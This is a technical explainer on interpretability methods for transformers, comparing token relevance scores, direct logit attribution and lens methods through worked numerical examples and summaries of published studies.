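Abbasi and colleagues motivate this factor with a finding by Oyama and colleagues that rarer and more informative words have longer embeddings, and they also expect longer vectors to contribute more to the weighted sums that attention computes. The second reason looks weak, because transformers normalise their vectors before attention uses them, which removes most differences in length. The factor is also fixed for each word, so "superb" gets the same multiplier in every review, even those where it had no influence.

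Regression tasks, such as rating how similar two sentences are, have no predicted class, so LogAt scores each token by the absolute distance between the output at its position and the model's actual output. A token whose position gives exactly the model's prediction therefore scores zero. This seems inconsistent with the argument for the classification version, which is that the tokens most similar to [CLS] matter most.

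### Carrying projections back to the input

Source-token contributions are parts of the actual logit, unlike LogAt scores, but each belongs to a position rather than a word. Ferrando and colleagues' simpler method, Logit, ignores the mixing between positions and adds up each position's contributions over all layers. Their other method, ALTI-Logit, traces the contributions back through this mixing to compute each word's share.

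ALTI-Logit starts with a matrix for each layer. Row *i* lists the proportion that each hidden state one layer below contributes to the hidden state at position *i*, and each row sums to 1. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives each input token's share of each later hidden state.

Suppose after layer 1 of a deeper model, the position of "superb" consists of 70% "superb" and 30% "acting", while the position of "but" consists of 90% "but" and 10% "drags". In layer 2, the position of "superb" draws 80% from itself and 20% from that of "but", so it now holds 56% "superb", 24% "acting", 18% "but" and 2% "drags". If attention in layer 3 carries 2 logits from this position to the read position, ALTI-Logit assigns 1.12 to "superb", 0.48 to "acting", 0.36 to "but" and 0.04 to "drags". It does the same for every position and layer, then adds up each word's shares to get its final score.

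In one of the paper's examples, GPT-2 Small continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" rather than "have". ALTI-Logit attributes this prediction to "report", the singular noun the verb must agree with, even though the plural "Impressionists" is right next to the verb.

However, the proportions measure only how much of a vector came from each word, not the direction of that part. In the example above, "drags" gets +0.04 because the position's total score was positive. The 2% that came from "drags" may well have pointed towards "negative", in which case its score should be below zero and the other words' scores should add up to more than 2.

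ALTI-Logit also doesn't trace the MLPs' contributions back to tokens. Its token scores sum to what attention contributed at the read position, which was 1.3 of the 2 logits in the two-layer example. The scores leave out the MLPs' 0.6, even though the MLPs computed it from a vector to which attention had added information about the words.

*DePass* carries one component per input token through the network and divides the MLP outputs among the tokens too. Each component keeps its own direction, so unlike a proportion, it can end up pointing towards "negative". DePass freezes the attention weights and divides each component by the scale of the full hidden state, as in direct logit attribution. The final projections add up exactly to the logit.

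The delicate step is the MLP. A neuron computes one activation from the full vector, and DePass has to decide how much of it belongs to each token. It takes the input that each component supplies to the neuron and passes these inputs through a softmax:

*αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)*

where *sᵢ* is the input from token *i*'s component and *αᵢ* its share of the neuron's output. If two tokens supply 2 and −1, they get 95% and 5%. The relevance rules of the previous section would give them 200% and −100%, since the total input is 1 and one of the tokens worked against it. DePass avoids such large cancelling scores, but it gives a token positive credit for a neuron that the token helped to suppress.

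In long texts, the formula can assign most of a neuron's output to tokens that supply nothing to it, because each such token still enters the softmax as exp(0) = 1. With a hundred of these tokens, a token that supplied 2 gets about 7% of the output and the other hundred get 93%. The paper compares alternatives to the softmax in an appendix. All of them can satisfy the sum, since any shares that add up to 1 will do so, and the exact total is therefore not evidence that the output is divided correctly.

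In its main evaluation, *DePass* scores the tokens in two sets of prompts for Llama-2-13b-chat. One set contains factual prompts, such as "Audible.com is owned by", and the other contains sentences like the one about Yvette and Angie. The first test masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured the relative drop in the probability of the correct answer. The drop was substantially larger with DePass scores than with gradient × input, integrated gradients, a third gradient method or three scores based on attention weights. When a second test kept only the top tokens and masked the rest, all the methods did about equally well, with the attention scores slightly ahead.

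This is good evidence that DePass finds tokens the model needs, at least compared with those baselines. The main comparison doesn't include relevance propagation or ALTI-Logit, which would have been closer competitors.

A token's score depends on the output direction chosen for the projection. In one of the paper's examples, a model completes "The artist lives in Berlin, the capital of" with "Germany", and DePass gives 5.27 to "capital" and 3.48 to "Berlin", even though only "Berlin" points to Germany. The score measures contributions only to the logit of "Germany", and "capital" presumably raises the logits of many countries. Projecting onto the difference between "Germany" and "France" might well reverse the order.

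The components can also be scored by a classifier instead of the output head. The same researchers trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful statements from hidden states, used DePass to trace its score to the words of the prompt, and masked the words most responsible. When the prompt contained false information, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 10% of the questions in one dataset correctly. Masking raised this to 43%, compared with 26% for an earlier method that masks tokens according to the classifier's score at their own positions. Across six models and two datasets, DePass did better than the earlier method in ten of twelve comparisons. This result is relevant to LogAt because, like the earlier method, LogAt judges a word by the hidden state at its own position.

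### Why early layers may not line up with the output

Direct logit attribution measures direct effects exactly, but a block in an early layer may have few of them, because it can write in any direction that a later layer can use.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, the output weights for "positive" are (1, 0), and an early layer writes (0, 5). The logit lens gives 0 at this point. A later MLP then adds 0.8 times the second coordinate to the first, so the final state is (4, 5) and the logit is 4. Direct logit attribution assigns all 4 to the MLP and nothing to the early layer that supplied the information. This is correct as a measure of direct effects, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a measure of importance.

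The *tuned lens*, from Belrose and colleagues, multiplies each hidden state by a matrix and adds a vector before applying the output head. Each layer has its own matrix and vector, trained to make the result match the model's final output as closely as possible. In the example, training could find the 0.8, so that the lens gives 4 for the early state.

But training a translation to match the model's output rewards any pattern that predicts that output, including one the model doesn't use. Suppose a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It might first compute "spider" and then "eight". Training would push the translation to give "eight" even at a layer where the model has only computed "spider".

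*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead in this way, and offers the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, as an alternative. The researchers measured how small changes to a hidden state affect the final hidden states at the same position and at later ones, rather than training a translation. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts, giving one matrix *J* per layer. The lens applies the usual normalisation and output head to *Jh*.

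In the two-coordinate example, *J* adds 0.8 times the second coordinate to the first, and the J-lens gives a score of 4. If *J* leaves the hidden state unchanged, the result is the logit lens. Without the averaging, *w·Jh* would be close to gradient × input, with a hidden state in place of the input. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, so the J-lens shows what a hidden state generally makes the model likely to output, rather than its effect in this case.

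On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens and the logit lens agreed closely in the last several layers. They diverged in earlier layers, where the J-lens still gave interpretable words and the logit lens often did not, though the researchers still found the logit lens quite useful. In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens's output was mostly noise too. The researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them.

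The researchers also tested whether J-lens directions influence the model's output. They prompted the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" ranked high in the J-lens. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

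They then split the model's full representation of each item into a part built from a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. This suggests that directions tied to the vocabulary matter far more for naming a concept than their share of the variance would indicate.

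Another experiment in the paper shows that such a readout can miss information the model uses. The model read a passage set in the past and had to predict the next word. Its prediction fitted the tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the J-lens. When the model instead had to say when the events took place, "past" did appear over the same passage. The model can therefore use a property of the text without representing it in a form that any of these lenses would show as a word, so a low projection is weak evidence that information is absent or unused.

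An informal attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 failed. In the 124-million-parameter version, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested. In the 355-million-parameter version, it did so at 22 of 23. The code seems to have been sound, since the J-lens results matched those of the logit lens exactly when *J* was set to leave hidden states unchanged. The first estimates of *J* used only 30 text sequences, but using 150 made little difference.

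This is less of a contradiction than it looks. The Anthropic researchers consider finding the next token early a fault in the tuned lens, so a test that rewards it isn't a fair test of the J-lens. However, the J-lens also did worse at predicting the following five tokens, which is closer to its purpose. GPT-2 is much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the logit lens already works fairly well on it, so the advantage of the J-lens may depend on the model.

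The attempt also showed that this way of ranking lenses can reward a lens for favouring commas and other common tokens. Both lenses share an output step with a bias that closely tracks each token's frequency. Removing this bias worsened the correct token's median rank under the logit lens from 43 to 910 at the earliest layer, although the logit lens still outperformed the other lens.

### Splitting a probability between layers

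The sums so far are of logits. Softmax doesn't preserve these sums, so they don't show which layer produced the probability of 95%. Nguyen proposed IG-Lens in June 2026 to attribute probabilities to layers. It applies integrated gradients to the output head alone, along a path that starts at an average hidden state and runs through the actual hidden states of successive layers. Each layer's score is the integral over the segment of the path that ends at its hidden state.

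By completeness, the integral over each stretch is the difference between the probabilities at its two ends. So a layer's score is

*p(layer) − p(previous layer)*

where *p* is the probability that the logit lens gives for the chosen word. Nguyen's default version computes exactly this and needs no gradients at all. The scores sum to the total change in probability, but so would the differences between successive values of anything else. Despite its name, IG-Lens amounts to subtracting one logit-lens reading from the next. It gives scores to layers at a position and doesn't divide them among the input tokens.

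A drawback of measuring scores in probabilities is that layers with equal effects on the logits can get very different scores. Suppose two answers start with equal logits, and two layers each add 3 to the logit difference. The probability of the favoured answer rises from 50% to 95.3% after the first layer and to 99.8% after the second, so the first layer gets a score of 0.453 and the second gets 0.045.

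Nguyen illustrates the method with a small Llama model that answers "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." For the word "capital", layer 12 gets 0.96 of a total of 1.00. For "anoi", the second part of "Hanoi", layer 16 gets 0.59. The contrast is plausible, since the city's name is harder to produce than a word repeated from the question. But the calculation used only layers 12 to 16, and the score for layer 12 covers all of the first twelve layers. Nguyen acknowledges that the scores depend on which layers the user includes.

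The method also ignores whatever a hidden state contributes through the attention blocks and MLPs above it, which Nguyen describes as the trade-off for an exact sum. A layer that supplies crucial information in the wrong coordinates would therefore get no credit, as in the two-coordinate example. Disabling layers would show whether the scores identify the ones that matter. If IG-Lens places the origin of a prediction at layer 12, disabling that layer should reduce the prediction's probability more than disabling a low-scoring layer. Nguyen calls this the primary test and says that a negative result would refute the claim with little effort, but the paper includes only a plan for the test.

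## When must the two scores agree by algebra?

Some agreement between token relevance and direct projections is guaranteed. If the logit is a linear function of a vector, gradient × input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and relevance propagation all reproduce that vector's direct projection. In a transformer, the step from the final hidden state to the logit is usually linear, but most earlier steps are not.

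### The last step

Let *h* be the final hidden state at the read position, and let the output head compute

*f = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b*

where *w* holds the weights for the chosen class and *b* is a bias. The direct projection *w·h* is this sum without the bias. The gradient with respect to *hₖ* is *wₖ*, so gradient × input gives entry *k* a score of *wₖhₖ*. Integrated gradients averages the gradient between zero and *h*, but the gradient is *wₖ* all the way along, so the score is again *wₖhₖ*. Relevance propagation starts with *f* and gives entry *k* the fraction *wₖhₖ/f* of it, which is also *wₖhₖ*. In all three cases the scores sum to *w·h*.

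Suppose three entries contribute 3, −1 and 0.5, and the bias adds −0.5. The logit is 2 and the direct projection is 2.5. Both methods give the entries 3, −1 and 0.5, and relevance propagation assigns the remaining −0.5 to the bias. An implementation that shares the bias equally among the inputs would instead subtract about 0.17 from each score. The stabiliser *ε* multiplies every relevance score by *|f|/(|f| + ε)*. With *ε* = 0.01, this shrinks the scores by about half a percent when the logit is 2 and by half when the logit is 0.01.

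Deletion gives the same answer, because setting *hₖ* to zero lowers the logit by exactly *wₖhₖ*. You and colleagues use this match in linear networks as a reason to treat relevance propagation as a substitute for deleting inputs one at a time, which takes more compute. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that scores from the methods they compared, including all three above, can predict the effect of removing any set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly, and that the methods are then equivalent. They also found that all the methods gave nearly the same results on a very shallow network that classified film reviews, because each word contributed almost independently of its context.

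Multiplying by the input is essential. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments that return $1.05 and $10 per dollar invested. The gradient ranks the second one higher, but $100,000 put into the first returns $105,000, while $1,000 put into the second returns only $10,000. Like these returns, a direct projection is a contribution to a total, so raw gradients or weights need not agree with it.

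The baseline *h′* also matters, because integrated gradients gives *w·(h − h′)*, the direct projection of the hidden state minus that of the baseline.

In a GPT-style model, *h* has to be the hidden state after the final normalisation. Gradient × input scores computed on the state before it nearly cancel, for the reason Ali and colleagues identified. Direct logit attribution avoids this by holding the normalisation scale constant, and doing the same in the gradient calculation restores the agreement.

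### A published code check

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used this identity to check their code in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They worked with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to express a hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Theirs has 32,768 features for layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They recorded the features at the last token of each short film review and trained a *linear probe*, here a logistic regression, to predict sentiment from them.

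They then scored the features with gradient × input, integrated gradients and SHAP, a method that averages a feature's effect over the orders in which features could be added. About 87% of the feature values are zero, and with a zero baseline gradient × input would give every one of those a score of zero. So the baseline was each feature's mean over 100 training sentences. For a feature with value *x*, baseline *μ* and weight *w*, all three methods must return

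*w(x − μ)*

The largest difference between them was less than one millionth, and the rank correlation was 1.000 across the 1,301 features with non-zero weights. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly present this as a sanity check on the implementation. It would have revealed a sign error, a different baseline in one of the methods, or one method explaining the probability while the others explained the logit.

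They also trained a non-linear probe, an MLP with 32 ReLU units that uses 116 of the features. A ReLU unit can be off at the baseline and on at the actual input, so the gradient now depends on where the method measures it. The rank correlation between the sizes of the scores fell to 0.80 for integrated gradients and gradient × input, 0.62 for integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 for SHAP and gradient × input.

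Finally, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful". For the linear probe, the three identical scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with their direction. For the non-linear probe, the correlations with size were between 0.20 and 0.28, and none of the correlations with direction was statistically significant. They conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that the methods have identified the features that matter causally.

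The linear result fits that conclusion, but the formula above suggests a simpler reason for the failure on direction. The scores in this test were averages over 2,000 held-out sentences. For the linear probe, each score is therefore the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean over those sentences and its mean over the 100 training sentences. Both samples came from the same dataset, so this difference should be close to zero, and its sign depends largely on which sentences were sampled. Multiplying the weight by it makes the sign of the score largely arbitrary. The raw weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. Among the features active in each sentence, the scores for individual sentences had a correlation of 0.14, compared with −0.31 for the averages.

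Xie and Al-Moubayed also deliberately chose different targets for the scores, which explain the probe, and the interventions, which test GPT-2. Each sentence's scores exactly account for how the linear probe's output differs from its output at the baseline. They could still fail to predict what happens in GPT-2 if it relies on different features.

### What the head reads

The identity covers only the hidden states that the head uses. With a linear head on [CLS], the gradient with respect to every other final hidden state is zero, so all the relevance at the last layer lies on [CLS]. For example, the final hidden state at "superb" has relevance 0 whether its position logit is 4 or −4. To compare LogAt's scores for the words of the review with token relevance, a user therefore has to propagate the relevance back through at least one attention layer, and the identity doesn't cover that step.

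Some classifiers instead average the final hidden states over all positions before applying the head. This is called *mean pooling*, and the logit, apart from any bias, is then

*f = (1/n) × (w·h₁ + … + w·hₙ)*

where *h₁* to *hₙ* are now the hidden states at the *n* positions. Each position's projection, divided by *n*, is an exact share of the logit. If four positions have position logits of 6, −2, 3 and 1, the logit is 2 and the shares are 1.5, −0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. Relevance propagation and zero-baseline integrated gradients give the same shares at the last layer, so LogAt must rank the positions in the same order as they do. These are still scores for positions, whose hidden states contain information from other words.

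BERT's standard classifier has a layer between the final hidden state of [CLS] and the class weights. This layer, the *pooler*, multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. The class weights apply to the pooler's output, so projecting the final hidden state directly onto them doesn't give a part of the logit. The code will still run, because in the smaller BERT the hidden state and each class's weight vector both have 768 entries.

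A projection that includes the pooler's matrix but omits the tanh can still give the wrong ranking. Suppose the [CLS] state is the sum of two parts. The first part sends 5 to one pooler unit, the second sends 1 to another, and the class weights for these units are 1 and 2. Without tanh, the contributions would be 5 and 2. With tanh, they are 1.00 and 1.52, so the second part contributes more. Gradient × input gives 0.001 for the first part, because tanh is almost flat at 5, and 0.84 for the second.

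Integrated gradients and relevance propagation both give 1.00 and 1.52 here. Ancona and colleagues explain why the two can match. Relevance propagation holds the ratio of tanh's output to its input constant. That ratio is the average slope of tanh between 0 and the input *z*, and integrated gradients averages the slope over the same range. The match fails if the pooler has biases, as BERT's does, because the integrated gradients path then starts from the bias instead of from 0.

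A sigmoid returns ½ at zero, so the ratio is no longer an average slope. At *z* = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, although the slope of a sigmoid never exceeds ¼. In experiments by Ancona and colleagues, relevance propagation through sigmoids concentrated the scores on a few inputs and failed to give meaningful results.

Ancona and colleagues prove that relevance propagation equals gradient × input in networks where ReLU is the only non-linearity. If the network also has no biases, scaling the input towards zero doesn't change which units are active, so the gradient stays constant along the path and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores too. The proof doesn't cover attention layers, which multiply activations by each other.

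Every head has a last vector that it combines linearly, and the identity holds there. For BERT's classifier, that vector is the pooler's output. Its entries don't correspond to words, so an exact match there is useful for testing code but not for finding out which words mattered.

### One layer of attention

Freezing attention extends the linear part of the network back by one step. Consider a model with a single attention layer, no MLP and a linear head. Apart from biases, its logit is

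*f = w·xᵣ + Σⱼ Aⱼ(w·uⱼ)*

where *xᵣ* is the vector at the read position before the layer, and *Aⱼ* and *uⱼ* are the attention weights and transformed value vectors from the previous section. If the weights *Aⱼ* are constants, each term in the sum is linear in the input at one position. Gradient × input therefore gives position *j* a score of *Aⱼ(w·uⱼ)*, which is its source-token contribution. CP-LRP gives the same number. The read position also receives *w·xᵣ* through the residual connection.

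Normalisation does not affect the agreement as long as both calculations hold the scale constant. Biases can cause small differences between the scores, because relevance propagation normally leaves the value bias out of the token scores, while the split by Ferrando and colleagues divides it among the tokens.

*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) notes that the rules that hold the attention weights and the scale constant match the way Elhage and colleagues linearise transformers. Arras and colleagues point out that ALTI-Logit makes the same two simplifications. The scores therefore match in one layer because the methods share these assumptions. AttnLRP doesn't treat the attention weights as constant. It sends only half of the relevance through the values, so its scores generally differ from source-token contributions even in this small model.

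With a second attention layer, the two scores no longer have to agree. Suppose the last layer carries 2 logits from the position of "superb". This is the sum of 3 from the word itself and −1 from "drags", because an earlier layer mixed information from "drags" into that position. The source-token contribution assigns the total of 2 to the position of "superb". Relevance propagation continues back to the input, where it assigns 3 to "superb" and −1 to "drags".

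A method that traces contributions back to the input tokens, such as DePass, can match relevance propagation through any number of attention layers. If attention and normalisation are frozen and there are no MLPs, the whole network is linear in the token embeddings. DePass would carry each token's component forward and take its dot product with *w* at the end. Relevance propagation in effect carries *w* backwards and takes its dot product with each embedding. Both calculate the same matrix product, so they must return the same token scores, apart from biases.

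This agreement no longer holds once the model has MLPs, because the attribution methods treat a neuron's output differently. DePass divides it with a softmax, relevance propagation divides it in proportion to signed contributions, and source-token contributions leave it out. In the two-layer example from the previous section, the logit is 2, but the source-token contributions sum to 1.3. Without biases, relevance propagation would divide the full 2 among the tokens, so the two sets of scores would have different totals.

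### Two tokens, four answers

Even in a single attention layer, scores for the same two tokens can differ widely without any mistakes in the code. Suppose [CLS] attends to token A with a weight of 0.7 and to token B with a weight of 0.3. Their value vectors project to 2 and −1, and nothing else contributes. The logit is

*0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1*

The position logits also require the final hidden states at A and B. Position A attends only to B, and its own residual projects to 1.5, so its position logit is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Position B attends only to A, and its own residual projects to −0.3, so its position logit is −0.3 + 2 = 1.7.

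In the deletion test, the user masks one token and lets the attention weights adjust to sum to 1 again. The last row of the table shows the Shapley value for the same kind of masking.

| Score | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-attention relevance, equal to the source-token contribution | 1.4 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Position logit | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Deletion effect | 2.1 | −0.9 | 1.2 |
| Shapley value | 2.05 | −0.95 | 1.1 |

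The position logits reverse the ranking. B's is higher because its position copied 2 logits of evidence from A, while A's position copied −1 from B. The classifier uses neither hidden state, so this copying has no effect on its output. A user who compared LogAt with relevance propagation here would find complete disagreement about which token supports the answer, and might wrongly suspect a bug.

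The deletion effects have the same signs as the frozen-attention scores but are larger. Without A, all the attention goes to B and the logit falls to −1, a drop of 2.1. Without B, the logit rises to 2, so the effect is −0.9. In general, if *pⱼ* is the projection of token *j*'s value vector and *f₋ⱼ* is the logit without that token, the deletion effect is

*Aⱼ(pⱼ − f₋ⱼ)*

The frozen-attention score, *Aⱼpⱼ*, compares the token's value with zero, while deletion compares it with the values of the tokens that take over its attention. For token A, the deletion score is higher by 0.7 × 1, because A's weight of 0.7 moves to a token that projects to −1. If both tokens projected to 2, deleting either one would change nothing, although the frozen-attention scores would be 1.4 and 0.6.

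Deleting A does match its frozen score if we set A's value vector to zero and keep the attention weights fixed. This lowers the logit from 1.1 to −0.3, a drop of 1.4. But no pair of additive scores can match all the masking results. Masking A lowers the logit by 2.1, masking B raises it by 0.9, and masking both lowers it by 1.1, since nothing is left. Scores that matched the first two results would sum to 1.2 instead of 1.1. This is a small instance of the proof by Ancona and colleagues that one number per token can't capture an interaction between tokens. Here the tokens interact by competing for attention.

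The Shapley value for A is 2.05, the average of its effect when it is added first (2) and when it is added after B (2.1). The Shapley value for B is −0.95. The frozen-attention scores are 1.4 for A and −0.3 for B. Both pairs sum to 1.1 because the Shapley value is 0.65 higher for A and 0.65 lower for B.

The choice of layer can also change the scores without changing the total. At the last layer, [CLS] has a relevance of 1.1 and the other two positions have 0. One attention layer earlier, [CLS] has 0 and the other two positions have 1.4 and −0.3.

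Suppose the head instead averaged the final hidden states at A and B. The logit would again be 1.1, and the shares of the two positions, 0.25 for A and 0.85 for B, would be exact. Token A contributes 1.5 at its own position and 2 at B's, while token B contributes −1 at A's position and −0.3 at its own. Averaging each token's contributions over the two positions gives frozen-attention relevance of 1.75 for token A and −0.65 for token B. Most of the logit would come from B's position, even though token B's contribution is negative at both positions.

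## What can make a comparison misleading?

The scores in the two-token example differed even though every calculation was correct. Comparing methods on real text also requires choosing which output to explain, how to turn vectors into word scores, and how to summarise agreement over many sentences. Any of these choices can make two methods look more or less alike than they are.

Researchers have judged explanations by their agreement since 2019. *Order in the Court* (2021) credits the practice to Jain and Wallace, who found only a weak rank correlation between attention weights and two other token scores, gradient × input and the effect of leaving out one word at a time. Abnar and Zuidema later presented higher correlation with word removal as an advantage of their attention-based method.

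### A shift in every logit

Adding the same number *t* to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by *eᵗ*. If *t* is constant, it acts as an extra output bias and changes word scores only under a method that divides the bias among the words. But if *t* depends on the input, it changes the scores of particular words.

Suppose the film review gets its logits of 2 and −1 from these contributions:

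| Word | "Positive" logit | "Negative" logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4 |
| drags | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| plot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | −1 | 3 |

If the model is changed so that "plot" adds 4 to both logits, they become 6 and 3, and the probability of "positive" is still 95%. In an explanation of the "positive" logit, however, "plot" scores 4 and outranks "superb". Relevance propagation and a direct projection could agree exactly on this, and both would highlight a word that has no effect on the prediction. If one method explained the logit and the other explained the difference between the logits, they would disagree about "plot" without either being wrong.

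Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified the image classifier VGG19 by adding to every logit ten times the summed activations from the upper left corner of the last pooling layer. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heat map method, then highlighted that corner when applied to the logits, whether it was supposed to locate a football or a dog. The network's probabilities, and heat maps computed from them, did not change. Further training would not remove the addition, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

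Lerma and Lucas added the shift themselves, so their result doesn't show how large such shifts are in ordinary models. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". That seems too strong, since they also observe that logit gradients in standard networks are highly structured. They hypothesize that a logit partly reflects how typical the input looks of its class. If so, a single logit may carry information about more than the choice between answers.

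Srinivas and Fleuret also point out that deletion tests can have the same problem. In the altered review model, deleting "plot" lowers the "positive" logit by 4 but changes no probability, so a test scored on that logit would reward a method for highlighting "plot". They recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

### What a logit difference fixes

Subtracting one logit from another cancels the shared term *t*. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (Florencio and Barton, 2025) shows that a logit difference equals the difference between the two log probabilities, because each log probability is the token's logit minus an amount that is the same for every token. The difference therefore depends only on the model's probabilities. It is also a single projection, so both kinds of score can explain it.

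Explaining the logit difference also accounts for a token's effect on the rival logit. In the table, "superb" adds 2.5 to the "positive" logit and subtracts 1.5 from the "negative" logit, so it contributes 4 to the difference. An explanation of the "positive" logit alone leaves out the 1.5.

A score for one token minus another depends on the researcher's choice of the second token. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends comparing two names, such as Mary and John, to cancel the effect of components that boost both. But a head that raises the logit of every name could score zero on "Mary" minus "John", even though it may be the reason the model produces a name at all.

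When there are many possible answers, a user can subtract the average of all the output weight vectors from the chosen answer's vector. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) suggests this for DeepLIFT, a method related to relevance propagation. The subtraction also removes any shift shared by all the logits. With two classes, it gives exactly half the logit difference, so it ranks the words in the same order as the difference does.

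### Logit shares and probability shares

How much a word changes the probability depends on which other words are present, even if it always adds the same amount to the logit difference. Suppose the logit difference starts at 0, "superb" adds 2 and "acting" adds 1, so "superb" supplies two thirds of the final difference. The probability of "positive" rises from 50% to 95%, a gain of 45 percentage points. "Superb" alone would raise it by 38 points and "acting" alone by 23, a total of 61. Removing "superb" from the full review lowers the probability by 22 points and removing "acting" instead lowers it by 7, a total of 29.

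Integrated gradients would split the 45 points into 30 and 15 in this linear case. These scores sum to 45, but they match neither the effect of adding a word nor the effect of removing one.

Logit contributions add up on the scale of *log-odds*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). *Forbidden Facts* (2023) proves that adding *c* to one answer's logit raises that answer's log-odds by exactly *c*, whatever the other logits are. When there are only two possible answers, the log-odds equal the difference between their logits.

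For gradient scores, the relation between the targets follows from a formula in Lerma and Lucas (2023), *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*:

*∂p/∂x = p × (∂z/∂x − Σᵢ pᵢ ∂zᵢ/∂x)*

Here *z* and *p* are the logit and probability of the chosen answer, and the sum runs over all answers. With two answers, the right-hand side is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of the logit difference. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the model is undecided (*p* = 50%), 0.0475 when *p* is 95%, and about 0.001 when *p* is 99.9%. It doesn't change how words rank within a review, but the reviews on which the model is most confident get the smallest scores.

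With three or more answers, the order can change too. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows that a Grad-CAM heat map for an answer's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that answer's logit heat map and each other answer's, with the other answers' probabilities as weights.

Taking the logarithm of the probability *p* doesn't stop the gradient from shrinking as *p* approaches 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which traces predictions to training examples, shows that the gradient of the log probability shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*, while the gradient of the log-odds does not vanish.

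Tests on images don't settle whether it is better to explain logits or probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that explaining logits located the relevant region better, and that researchers often fail to distinguish clearly between the two. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), switching from probabilities to logits made a variant of integrated gradients worse in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. Whichever is used, both methods in a comparison need to explain the same quantity.

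### From vectors to word scores

Direct projections can be positive or negative, but users of gradient methods often report the length of a vector or the sum of its absolute entries, which are never negative. Suppose a method scores "superb" at 3, "drags" at −2.5 and "the" at 0.1. The correlation between these scores and their absolute values is only 0.19. A comparison between a signed and an unsigned method could show almost no agreement even if the underlying scores were identical.

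Tokenisers split rarer words into *subword pieces*, and the choice of norm also determines whether the pieces' scores can be added to get the score of the whole word. Arras and colleagues use the sum of absolute entries or the squared length for gradients because both can be added in this way. Plain lengths can't, since two pieces with lengths 3 and 4 have a joint length of 5 rather than 7.

Even with signed scores, the pieces of a word can be combined in more than one way. Suppose "unwatchable" is split into three pieces that score −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7 for "positive", while "dull" is one token and scores −1.5. The sum for "unwatchable" is −2.4, which makes it stronger evidence against the film than "dull", but the average is −0.8, which makes it weaker. Only the sum preserves additivity, but that is no reason to prefer it for position logits, which don't sum to anything in particular.

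Normalisation can make the two methods disagree when only one of them holds the scale fixed. Suppose token A contributes (3, 0) and token B contributes (0, 4) to a final hidden state of (3, 4). The model divides this vector by its length, 5, and applies output weights of (1, 0), which gives a logit of 0.6.

| Calculation | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, scale frozen | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
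| Gradient × input, scale differentiated | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Deletion effect | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

B doesn't point towards the answer, but it makes the vector longer and so dilutes A's contribution. Freezing the normalisation scale hides this effect. Differentiating through the scale recovers B's effect almost exactly but understates A's, and the resulting scores sum to zero, as Ali and colleagues proved for layer normalisation. Direct logit attribution freezes the scale, so if it disagrees with ordinary gradients about B, that isn't evidence of an error in either method.

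How a method treats biases can reverse a ranking. Suppose tokens A and B have attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their value vectors project to 0.2 and 0.8 before the model adds a bias that projects to 1. Leaving out the bias, as relevance propagation does, gives contributions of 0.14 for A and 0.24 for B, so B ranks higher. Dividing the bias according to attention, as Ferrando and colleagues do, gives 0.84 and 0.54, so A ranks higher.

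Special tokens such as [CLS] can hide disagreement between methods. Suppose one method scores [CLS] at 10 and the three words of a text at 1, 2 and 3, while another scores [CLS] at 10 and the same words at 3, 2 and 1. The correlation is 0.92 over all four tokens but −1 over the words alone.

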